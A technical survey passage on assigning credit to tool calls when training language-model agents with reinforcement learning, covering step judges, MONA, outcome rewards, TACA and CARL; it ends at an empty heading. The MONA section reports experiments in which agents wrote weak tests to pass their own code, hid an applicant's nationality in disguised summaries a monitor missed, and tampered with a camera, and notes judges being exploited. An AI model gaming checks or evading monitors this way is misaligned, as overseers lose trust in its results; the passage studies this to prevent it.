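Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later, such as when the agent uses or ignores a page it retrieved. Neutral steps are only about 5% of the total, so a judge could mislabel nearly all of them and still have a high overall score. That score would understate the harm these errors do to an agent that explores a lot.

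The judges in this test also had an advantage that a judge at the moment of the call wouldn't have, because they read the complete attempt before labelling any of it. A judge that stops reading at the call must predict what these judges could look up. (Trainers can also show a judge the gold answer, or ask for written comments instead of labels.)

Step labels can be misleading in aggregate as well as individually. The weakest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and had less time to make mistakes. If a trainer rewarded only the share of good steps, giving up early could increase an agent's reward.

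*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a task closer to what training requires. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history up to some point, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the judge has to pick the correct one without seeing what follows. Some wrong actions came from asking a model for the next step partway through a correct attempt. For others, a language model identified the first mistake in a failed attempt and proposed a correction. Three models then checked the pairs, and people reviewed some of the disputed ones.

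Guessing would score 50% on the test. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 75.1% and GPT-5 74.4%, while judges trained to grade mathematics or web navigation scored between 49% and 53%. A 4-billion-parameter judge that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning reached 78.6%, although some of its training data came from two of the test's four sources.

On cases from BFCL, however, Claude scored 45.9% and GPT-5 44.1%, both worse than guessing. One published case from this group may show why. A user wants to copy files into another directory, but the copying tool works only on files in the current directory, so the right action is to change directory first. The wrong action, copying straight away, looks more like progress, so a judge that looks for progress will tend to prefer it.

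That is only one case, and the labels may also be wrong. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were two of the three models that checked the pairs by answering whether the supposedly correct action was better. It is odd that they approved the labels and then disagreed with more than half of them in a blind test. Still, the small trained judge scored 86.4% on the same group, so the labels followed a consistent pattern that it could learn.

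### Training on step grades

Imperfect grades can still be good enough for training. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, used them to train computer-use agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of ten rounds has two stages:

1. The agent attempts 256 web tasks, and the trainer saves the situations it meets along the way.
2. For each saved situation, the agent proposes several next actions. A judge marks each one as correct or incorrect, and GRPO compares them with one another.

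The agent never carries out the proposals in the second stage. The judge sees the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the target of the proposed click marked. It is told to predict what the action would do, a "mental rollout", before deciding whether the action advances the task.

This design assigns the score to the right tokens. Ordinary GRPO compares whole attempts, but here all the proposals start from the same point, so any difference in score is due to the next action.

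He and colleagues compared this with step-by-step training on reference matches, where the references came from the agent's own successful attempts. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Test | 4B: untrained | 4B: matching | 4B: PRO-CUA | 8B: untrained | 8B: matching | 8B: PRO-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 27.5 | 34.7 | 42.4 | 25.6 | 33.8 | 43.2 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 18.1 | 27.8 | 34.7 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 30.6 |
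| Online Mind2Web | 16.7 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 12.2 | 26.2 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA won five of the six comparisons and made large gains over the untrained models in all six. Most of its lead over matching seems to come from having more usable data, since a judge can also grade steps from failed attempts, while matching needs a successful attempt to supply the reference. When both methods trained only on situations from successful attempts, judge grades beat matching by about 2 points on WebVoyager (36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge, against 34.7%), compared with a 7.7-point lead for the full method.

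GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposals and a small Qwen model approved over 70%, yet the agents trained with each judge were almost equally good. GRPO uses only differences within a group, so a judge's general leniency cancels out unless it approves everything. A consistent preference for one kind of action over another does not cancel out. The judge is instructed to reject actions that waste a step, so if it wrongly rejected preparatory actions as wasteful, the agent would learn to skip them.

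These results are good evidence that step grades are a practical training signal. They don't show that step grades work better than a final reward, because neither of He and colleagues' baselines applied reinforcement learning to whole attempts.

### Rewarding a call for its foreseen use

A judge can score a tool call on its own and still take later steps into account. For example, a judge who knows that the agent must compare two records can reward it as soon as it opens the first one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), and argued that it is safer than learning from consequences.

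Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model. It may consider effects any distance ahead, but must not base the estimate on what happened after the action. Training then treats each step as if it were the last. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer recognizes how each step helps.

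This can speed up learning for an agent that rarely follows up. In the two-record problem, such an agent's first call had an advantage of only 0.045. An overseer who would go on to open the second record can value the first call at 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which gives the agent a strong reason to open the first record before it has learned to use what the record contains. A more cautious overseer could predict what this agent would do next, which would lower the approval towards the ordinary value.

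Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They define a multi-step hack as one in which at least two steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high reward. The quoted phrase also describes opening the two records. A method that passes reward back from a final success to the steps that prepared it will also reward the steps that prepared a faked success. The overseer might notice nothing wrong with any single step.

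They tested this in three simple environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but undemanding tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
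- **Loan decisions.** A language model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded decision. Ordinary training produced summaries that passed on the information in a disguised form, which a monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
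- **A grid with a camera.** A simulated agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. When training took enough future steps into account, the agent learned to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In the two language-model environments, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first. This is good evidence that passing reward back to the first step caused the hacks. But these tasks had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments to make hacking possible. The experiments show that the problem can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary tool use.

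In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result a frozen model got when it finished the loan task from each summary. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model. MONA therefore rules out Math-Shepherd's method of estimating a step's value, which is to restart from that step and count successes.

Under MONA, an agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer with a single step, and judges can be exploited. Wan and colleagues measured this for judges that score whole attempts. When an agent was trained against one such judge, CUAJudge, the share of attempts the judge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points, but the share that passed a rule-based check rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

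PRO-CUA has a similar structure to MONA, although He and colleagues adopted it to save computation and use more data. PRO-CUA's judge predicts the effect of an unexecuted action, and training optimises only the current step. The results suggest that such predictions alone can train a useful agent on real websites, where the next sensible click is often visible on the screen.

### A call whose use no judge foresees

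Suppose a coding agent is working on a program whose tests fail only on some machines. In 1% of its attempts it checks the machine's time zone, which is the cause, and it succeeds in 90% of those attempts. It succeeds in 40% of the rest. The value at the start is 0.405, so the check has an advantage of +0.495.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover that checking the time zone helps, even if nobody understands why. This takes some luck, since only about 8% of groups of eight attempts would include the check, but the check scores well whenever it appears. Under MONA, a judge who sees no reason to look at the time zone will grade the check below a more obvious step. Training then makes the check rarer, however often it leads to success, because the score doesn't count those successes.

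Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They advise against using MONA on current systems, because developers can probably still detect and fix those systems' hacks. They present it as preparation for agents that people can no longer evaluate.

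Judging each step on its own may lose less with tool calls than with Go moves. A judge can see that reading a log file is sensible without guessing what it contains, so it can approve many calls by type. The time-zone check is a problem only if the judge fails to recognise that time zones can differ between machines. The agent could also explain its reasons before the judge decides, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes it easier to win approval with a persuasive but bad step.

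Another option is to train the agent on outcomes over the next few steps and use approval for everything beyond that. If the time-zone check helped within those steps, the agent could learn to do it from experience. In the camera environment, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made the hack more likely.

A trainer could also let the judge learn from past results, so that it starts to approve time-zone checks after seeing them work. The more the approval depends on results, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same incentive to hack. Farquhar and colleagues left open how much dependence is safe. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to study that question in the grid environment. It reproduces the original contrast between MONA and ordinary training, then adds several kinds of learned approval that fall between the two. A grid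 with two blocks is much simpler than the work of an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, and an equivalent experiment on real tool use would need tasks that allow both useful surprises and hacks.

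## What does the final result alone teach an agent?

A trainer can also leave individual calls unscored, reward the agent only for completing the task, and rely on a large number of attempts to separate useful calls from useless ones. This needs no judge or reference solution, and it can reward a call whose use nobody foresaw, such as the time-zone check.

### How useful calls gain credit on average

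GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so no single attempt shows which call helped. The average over many attempts does. Suppose that in the two-record problem the agent opens the first record half the time (q = 0.5) and, having done so, opens the second 90% of the time (p = 0.9). Its average reward is 0.725. Attempts that include the first call succeed 95% of the time. In those successes the call gets 1 − 0.725 = +0.275, and in the failures it gets −0.725. The average is

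0.95 × 0.275 − 0.05 × 0.725 = +0.225

which is the first call's true advantage. (These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

The comparison is fair because the model samples its next action, so two attempts with identical transcripts can diverge by chance, much as patients in a randomised trial get different treatments by chance. If success rates after the two actions still differ over many attempts, the difference must come from the choice of action and what followed it.

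If p is only 0.1, the call gets +0.475 in 55% of the attempts that include it and −0.525 in the other 45%. The average is +0.025, so training still makes the call more likely overall, but nearly half of the individual updates make it less likely.

### An enabling call is hard to learn before the agent can use its result

How many attempts does it take for the benefit of the first call to stand out from chance? Let s be the success rate with the call. Without the call it is 0.5. With n attempts of each kind, the gap between the two observed rates has a standard error of √([s(1 − s) + 0.25]/n). Requiring the gap to be at least two standard errors gives

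n = 4 × [s(1 − s) + 0.25] / (s − 0.5)²

| Chance of following up (p) | Success with the first call | Success without it | Attempts needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 50% | about 800 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 50% | about 85 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 28 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% | about 6 |

The call and its result are the same in every row. If the agent also makes the first call in only a tenth of its attempts, it needs about 4,400 attempts in total for the top row.

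Training adjusts the model slightly after every batch, whether or not the result is clear. The correct parts of these adjustments add up, while the random parts partly cancel. The counts in the table indicate roughly when the accumulated signal exceeds the noise.

The agent can learn the second call before the first. Once it has opened the first record, opening the second raises its success rate from 50% to 100%, and about four attempts of each kind are enough to detect a gap that large. With p and q both at 0.1, the agent opens both records once in 100 attempts on average, so collecting four examples would take about 400 attempts. Training on them raises p, which then makes the first call easy to learn too.

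This works less well for longer chains. If a task needs five calls in a row and the agent makes each with probability 0.1, it completes the chain on average once in 100,000 attempts. Outcome rewards can only strengthen a combination that the agent already sometimes produces, so the agent's capability at the start of training matters a great deal.

### Two errors within one attempt

Giving every call in an attempt the same score routinely penalizes useful calls when the attempt fails and rewards calls that contributed nothing when it succeeds, though averages hide both errors.

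An idle call, such as opening an irrelevant third record, has a true advantage of zero, so its rewards and punishments balance in the long run, but often not within a group. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and each attempt has a 50% chance of including the idle call. In an average of 5 groups out of 8, the call will appear more often in the successes than in the failures, or the reverse, and training will make it more or less likely accordingly. The outcome reward does not correct this change afterwards, though some methods do so indirectly by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. An agent can therefore pick up habits that merely happened to accompany success.

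### When training makes an agent worse

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained on whole-attempt rewards often improved at first and then collapsed. The study used four environments: a single choice between gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and WebShop. On the gambling task, the models reasoned about the options in varied ways early in training, but later repeated nearly the same text each time. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap" and suggest that training too strongly reinforces shortcuts that earned rewards early on.

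A drop in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task was an early sign of the collapse. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until about step 90. A smaller spread also gives GRPO less to learn from. Sudden spikes in the size of the updates usually meant that the model would not recover.

The main remedy is to train only on the tasks whose attempts vary most in reward. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. This filtering helped GRPO less.

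Credit assignment between calls does not explain all of this. Models collapsed even on the gambling task, which has only one turn and so no earlier calls to misjudge. The models that collapsed were also small, at 0.5 billion parameters, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained successfully on WebShop. Another finding is closer to the idle-call problem. When rewards reflected only success, models wrote reasoning that did not match the state of the game. Such reasoning earns the same reward as accurate reasoning whenever the attempt succeeds.

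### How tool calls can end up with negative credit

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to solve mathematics problems with the help of code it wrote and ran. Its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

The paper traces this to three effects that reinforce one another.

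**Failed attempts contain more tool text.** The training method was a version of GRPO that counts each attempt's reward once per turn when averaging rewards. Under this method, the advantages of all the tool-call tokens in a group have a negative sum exactly when failed attempts contain more such tokens per turn than successful ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed.

Suppose three attempts succeed with one call and one answer each, and a fourth fails after five calls and an answer. Six of the 12 turns are in successful attempts, so the average reward per turn is 0.5, and the advantage is +1 for those turns and −1 for the rest. If each call is 50 tokens long, the calls in successful attempts contribute +150 and those in the failed attempt contribute −250. The total is −100, although every successful attempt used the tool.

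**Long attempts count for more.** The method averages over all the tokens in a batch, so an attempt with three times as many tokens has three times the weight. The original GRPO gave each attempt the same weight. Failed attempts tend to be longer. Compared with equal weighting, averaging over tokens turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

When a call fails to run, the model usually tries again. If the final answer is still wrong, all the retries, even those that ran correctly, get the same negative advantage as the original error. The retries also make the attempt longer, which increases its weight.

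A negative total doesn't by itself prove that training discourages tool use. Late in a failing attempt, the agent's next step is likely to get a negative score whether it is a call or an answer. If the agent returned to exactly the same point many times, the penalties on calls and answers would cancel out. In practice a long transcript rarely occurs twice, so the penalty applies only to what the agent happened to write, which in these attempts was often a tool call. This explanation is plausible, but the results after the researchers changed the credit are better evidence for it.

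Their method, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts:

1. **Advantage projection.** If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, TACA adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. In the example above the average is −100/400 = −0.25, so calls in successful attempts go from +1 to +1.25 and calls in the failed one from −1 to −0.75.
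2. **Decision contrast.** TACA compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts at the same problem that did not. It adds the difference to the few tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. The correction shrinks when either kind of attempt is rare.
3. **Supervised replay.** TACA stores calls from attempts that reached the right answer and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context.

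Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose for all four models:

| Model | Turn-level GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 28.63% | 33.24% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 39.90% | 43.51% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 42.59% | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 13.61% | 15.17% |

On WebShop, the smallest Qwen model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. GiGPO, a rival method that assigns credit to individual steps, reached 65.0%.

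Removing any one part of TACA from that model lowered its score on the mathematics tests by between 2.7 and 3.0 points. These losses add up to 8.7 points, almost twice the total gain of 4.6, so the parts seem to depend on one another. The score fell without advantage projection even though the other two parts were still active, which supports the diagnosis.

None of TACA's three parts identifies which call helped. Projection raises all the calls in a group by the same amount, the contrast only concerns whether to use a tool at all, and replay copies idle calls from successful attempts along with the useful ones. TACA stops outcome training from suppressing tool use in general, but it does not solve the problem of the first record.

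### What agents have learned from outcomes alone

Despite these errors, the method can teach an agent to combine results. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with a reward only for an exact match on the final answer. They gave no reward for correct formatting and used no learned reward model. The 7-billion-parameter model made more searches as training went on, although searching itself earned no reward.

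Jin and colleagues compared their agents with a standard method called retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages once, using the question itself as the query, and gives them to an untrained model. Averaging their exact-match scores over three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-hop questions gives:

| System | 3B: general | 3B: multi-hop | 7B: general | 7B: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
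| One retrieval, no training | 42.6 | 15.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 47.6 | 17.4 | 52.5 | 36.1 |
| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | 42.1 | 25.3 | 46.7 | 32.5 |

The larger models gained most on multi-hop questions, where one search is least likely to be enough. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without a search engine averaged only 22.4 on these questions, so practice at answering does not explain the whole gain.

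The starting model can matter a great deal, as the 3-billion-parameter results show. The base model, which had no prior training in following instructions, improved on general questions but gained only 2 points on multi-hop ones, while the instruction-tuned model gained 10. The base model may have rarely made good use of a first result, leaving training with few successful combinations to strengthen. The 7-billion-parameter base model did not have this problem, which fits the same explanation if it was already capable enough before training. However, these are single training runs, and other differences between the models could be responsible.

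Training on outcome rewards can still give different steps different credit. The results in the table come from PPO, which uses its critic to give different tokens different advantages. GRPO learned faster in the same experiments, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO remained stable. GRPO's final scores were about 1 point higher for three of the four models and 8 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter base model, so the critic's estimates brought no consistent gain on these short tasks.

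Other search agents learned similarly. *ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO without examples of reasoning steps to imitate, and *R1-Searcher* (2025) used two stages of outcome-based training without initial fine-tuning on demonstrations.

### Is step-by-step feedback necessary in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions, learning from total rewards needs not many more attempts than learning from a reward at every step. Their method starts with a fixed collection of n attempts, each with H steps and a known total reward. It looks for a function r that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible:

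minimise Σ [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − total reward]²

An ordinary algorithm can then train on these estimated step rewards. The theorem limits the error in the predicted performance of any policy π:

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all pairs of a state and an action, between how often π takes that action in that state and how often the policy that collected the data did.

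The result is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel. If one step gets 0.3 too much and another gets 0.3 too little, the total still matches. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can do little harm if many different attempts pass through the same states. An overestimate before a shared state would have to be offset in every continuation from that state, so the errors before and after it must each be nearly constant across those attempts.

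The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The true step rewards add up to the total, and the true reward function is among the candidates.
- The data cover the situations that the new policy will meet, so C is not too large.
- The state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

Coverage is the difficult one for language model agents because their state usually includes the whole transcript, so different attempts seldom pass through the same state. Jia and colleagues note that when each action is added to the state, covering states becomes the same as covering entire trajectories. In the two-record problem, an agent whose p and q rise from 0.1 to 0.9 opens both records 81 times as often as before, so C is at least 81 after two decisions. If each of 20 decisions became twice as likely, the whole trajectory would become about a million times as likely.

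Even with good coverage, keeping the same error bound requires the number of attempts to grow with H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be much lower, but a theorem that ignores factors like H³ can't show that step feedback isn't worth collecting.

The step rewards in this theorem also differ from the step scores that a good judge provides. In the two-record problem, the true reward for opening either record is 0, and only the answer earns 1, so a trainer who sees all the step rewards learns nothing beyond the final score. A judge who recognises that the first record will be needed provides a forecast of the value of opening it. The theorem does not show that such forecasts are unnecessary.

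Jia and colleagues also prove that if a trainer uses the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards, the best policy under those rewards is also the best one for the original task. This is because the advantages a new policy collects add up, on average, to how much it outperforms the fixed one. Using action values instead can lead to a worse policy.

A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that collect their own data as they learn. Its algorithm again needs only total rewards, provided that some fixed distribution of data would cover all the policies under consideration. But the paper also constructs problems with only two steps, described by d numbers, in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d if the agent sees only the total reward, and roughly with d² if it sees the reward for each step. These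 problems are artificial, and they show only that learning from total rewards is not always as efficient as learning from step rewards.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Several developers have published how they reward their agents. Most combine a reward for the final outcome with some signal about the steps, but the step signals rarely measure whether a particular tool result was useful.

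*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method closest to pure outcome training. It rewards whole attempts at coding, tool-use and search tasks. For search, the reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, with light checks on intermediate results where available. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GLM-4.5, learned agent tasks through outcome supervision and repeated training on its own outputs.

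*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), by contrast, calls outcome rewards insufficient for attempts that may contain thousands of actions and up to 192,000 tokens. MiniMax adds rewards for well-structured reasoning, penalties for malformed tool calls and for mixing languages, and a reward for finishing quickly. Each action then gets credit for the rewards that come after it. This teaches the model more about the form of its calls, but an enabling call still depends on the final result for most of its credit. The speed reward discourages idle calls, but it equally discourages preparation that the agent hasn't yet learned to use.

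*Agent World Model* (2026), a research project on synthetic training environments, has a simpler step signal. A call in the wrong format ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the final result.

Two other designs address the difficulty of getting started. The 35-billion-parameter agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) learns from examples of tool use before starting reinforcement learning, in which failed attempts also get a score for partial progress. A near miss therefore ranks above an attempt that made little progress. Successful attempts don't get this score because they already meet all the criteria. In the two-record example, the initial training could raise p before the agent has to discover anything by chance, and the partial scores provide a signal even when every attempt in a group fails.

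Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 learns to divide work among several sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its reward combines the task outcome with bonuses for parallel work that saves time and for sub-agents that finish their tasks. The bonuses encourage the agent to try parallel work before it is good at it. The developers reduce both to zero during training, which stops the agent from creating unnecessary sub-agents just to collect them.

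## Can a model learn to predict how much a tool result will help later?

A trainer can use a trained critic to predict the final reward at every point of an attempt, then credit each tool call with the change in that prediction. This change is the temporal-difference error. The critic can learn from the final rewards of the agent's own attempts, so nobody has to label individual steps.

### Why the credits add up

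Let V₀ be the predicted chance of success at the start of an attempt, V₁ the prediction after the first step, and so on up to V_N, the prediction just before the last step. Let R be the final reward. Each step gets the change in the prediction, and the last step gets the reward minus the last prediction:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_N − V_{N−1}) + (R − V_N) = R − V₀

Every prediction except V₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. The total depends only on the result and the starting prediction, regardless of the number of steps or how bad the predictions in between are.

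An agent therefore can't raise its total credit by making idle calls. Suppose the critic's prediction starts at 0.30 and the agent succeeds after three calls, for a total of 0.70. If the agent also makes ten idle calls before succeeding, the total is still 0.70. If the critic wrongly raised its prediction by 0.05 after each idle call, those calls would get 0.50 in unearned credit, but the other steps would get 0.50 less. With a fixed bonus of 0.05 per call, the idle calls would add 0.50 to the total.

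Although the credits cancel in the total, each idle call in this example still gets +0.05. If training uses only each step's own credit, it makes the idle calls more likely and applies the matching penalty to whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

### Older versions of the idea

Extra rewards for progress can backfire. In a 1998 case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards a goal, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

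Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the following for a move from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a rider who makes a loop returns to the same potential and gets no net shaping reward. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always zero, shaping subtracts the same starting potential from every policy's total reward, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, could make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

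Using a critic's prediction as the potential gives the credits described above. But the guarantee applies to an agent that maximises the total, so it doesn't cover a method that trains each step only on its own credit.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a delayed reward with rewards along the way, whereas potential-based shaping adds rewards to the original one. A recurrent network reads an attempt step by step and predicts its total reward, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. A correction at the end makes these rewards add up to the attempt's actual total reward. If the predictions are accurate, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward.

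On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives. The results were closer on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 and slower on 20. Its clearest gains were in games with late rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warned that prediction errors can create spurious rewards. When the prediction changes but the true expected return doesn't, the learner receives that error as a reward.

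### How CARL scores a tool call

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, applied this kind of credit to language models that use tools. Their method, CARL (Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning), divides an attempt at the points where a tool call changes the transcript. The model calls tools by writing Python code, which can include a search function. There are three kinds of segment:

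- invoke: the model reasons and writes a block of code, then the program runs it and appends the output
- assimilate: the model reads the output and writes a short extract, which then replaces the raw output in the transcript
- commit: the model writes its final answer

An attempt with K calls has 2K + 1 segments. The limit is 15 segments, which allows seven calls.

The critic is a small network attached to the language model. At each boundary between segments, it outputs a number from 0 to 1. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the final reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given kind of situation, this error is smallest when the number equals the share of attempts that succeed from there, so the critic learns to predict the chance of success.

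Suppose the critic predicts 0.30 at the start and 0.55 after a search finds a useful page. The model then writes an extract that leaves out part of what it needs, and the prediction falls to 0.40, but the model still answers correctly.

| Segment | Before | After | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Assimilate | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Commit | 0.40 | 1 (right answer) | +0.60 |

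The credits sum to 0.70, which is 1 − 0.30. PPO applies each segment's credit to every token in that segment, whereas GRPO would have given all three segments the same positive advantage. If the answer had been wrong, the last credit would have been −0.40, but the search's credit would still have been +0.25.

Writing the extract is risky when results matter only in combination, because the model has to decide what to keep before it has seen the other result, and later segments can't go back to the raw page. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from the trained 7-billion-parameter model and attributed 16 to an extract that dropped a needed fact. These made up 10 of the 45 errors on questions with two linked facts and 1 of the 20 on questions with four, so they were not more common on longer chains.

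### The warm-up

A new critic's predictions are close to random, so Kumar and colleagues trained it before changing how the agent acts. They first asked the untrained model each question five times without tools. If the model was right at least once, they counted the question as easy, meaning within the model's own knowledge. They then collected attempts where the model had to use a tool and others where it wasn't allowed to, so the critic's training data covered both easy and hard questions, with and without tools.

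The warm-up used 32,000 attempts and ended only when the critic passed three checks on held-out attempts. One check was that its prediction usually moved in the right direction after a search. The warm-up took about 185 hours on an H100 graphics processor for the 3-billion-parameter model and 420 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took about 175 and 400 hours, so the warm-up roughly doubled the total computing time. After the warm-up, the critic kept learning from new attempts.

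### What CARL achieved

The comparison was with Search-R1, which Kumar and colleagues retrained on the same questions with the same search engine. Its PPO version also got the critic warm-up. MuSiQue, a set of questions that each link two to four facts, was not in the training data. The percentages of right answers were:

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
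| 3B: Search-R1, GRPO | 34.4 | 34.3 | 8.6 | 25.8 |
| 3B: Search-R1, PPO | 30.2 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| 3B: CARL | 40.4 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 35.4 |
| 7B: Search-R1, GRPO | 39.1 | 36.8 | 18.5 | 31.5 |
| 7B: Search-R1, PPO | 42.8 | 41.7 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| 7B: CARL | 47.9 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 42.2 |

CARL's average score was 6.7 points higher than the best baseline average at 7B and 9.6 points higher at 3B. On MuSiQue, its gains over the same baselines were 8.3 and 12.5 points. The 12.5-point gain overstates CARL's advantage a little, because it is measured against GRPO, and the PPO version scored higher on MuSiQue. The gain over PPO is 9.0 points. Results were similar with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where CARL averaged 31.9 and the better baseline averaged 23.6.

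CARL also made fewer unnecessary tool calls. On questions within the 7-billion-parameter model's own knowledge, it used a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for Search-R1 with PPO, and was more accurate (87.0% against 77.2%). On the other questions, it used tools 97.8% of the time.

The reward doesn't penalise tool calls, so this selectivity must come from the credits. A likely reason is that when the prediction is already 0.95, a search can raise it by at most 0.05, while a confusing result can lower it by much more. But at 3B, CARL still used a tool on a third of the questions that the untrained model had answered correctly in all five attempts.

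### Was it the credit that helped?

CARL differs from Search-R1 in several ways, including the extracts, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the credit. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran controls at 3B that kept the rest of the system the same.

One control experiment varied λ (lambda), a standard setting for how much credit from later steps is added to earlier ones. Each segment gets its own credit, plus λ times the next segment's, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on. At λ = 1, this adds up to the final reward minus the prediction made before the segment. The table applies several values of λ to the worked example and shows the trained models' average scores over five tests: the three search tests, one of school arithmetic and one of questions about financial tables.

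| λ | Search | Poor extract | Right answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CARL) | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.60 | 48.0 |
| 0.1 | +0.24 | −0.09 | +0.60 | 48.1 |
| 0.2 | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.60 | 47.7 |
| 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.15 | +0.60 | 44.8 |
| 1 | +0.70 | +0.45 | +0.60 | 40.9 |

At λ = 1, every segment of a successful attempt gets positive credit and every segment of a failed one gets negative credit. The poor extract in the example is rewarded when λ is about 0.25 or higher. The scores fall over a similar range, but one invented example can't show where the change should occur.

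Another control kept CARL's extracts but used ordinary token-by-token credit. It averaged 25.1 on the three search tests, barely above Search-R1 with PPO. So the extracts alone improve the score little, and most of the gain seems to depend on how CARL assigns credit.

The position of the boundaries matters too. Giving a search and its extract one shared credit lowered the five-test average from 48.0 to 46.0, with the largest loss on MuSiQue. Placing the same number of boundaries at line breaks gave 43.6, and placing them at random gave 42.2. These two variants also lose the separate credit for the extract, so the losses can't be added together.

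### What happens when the critic is wrong

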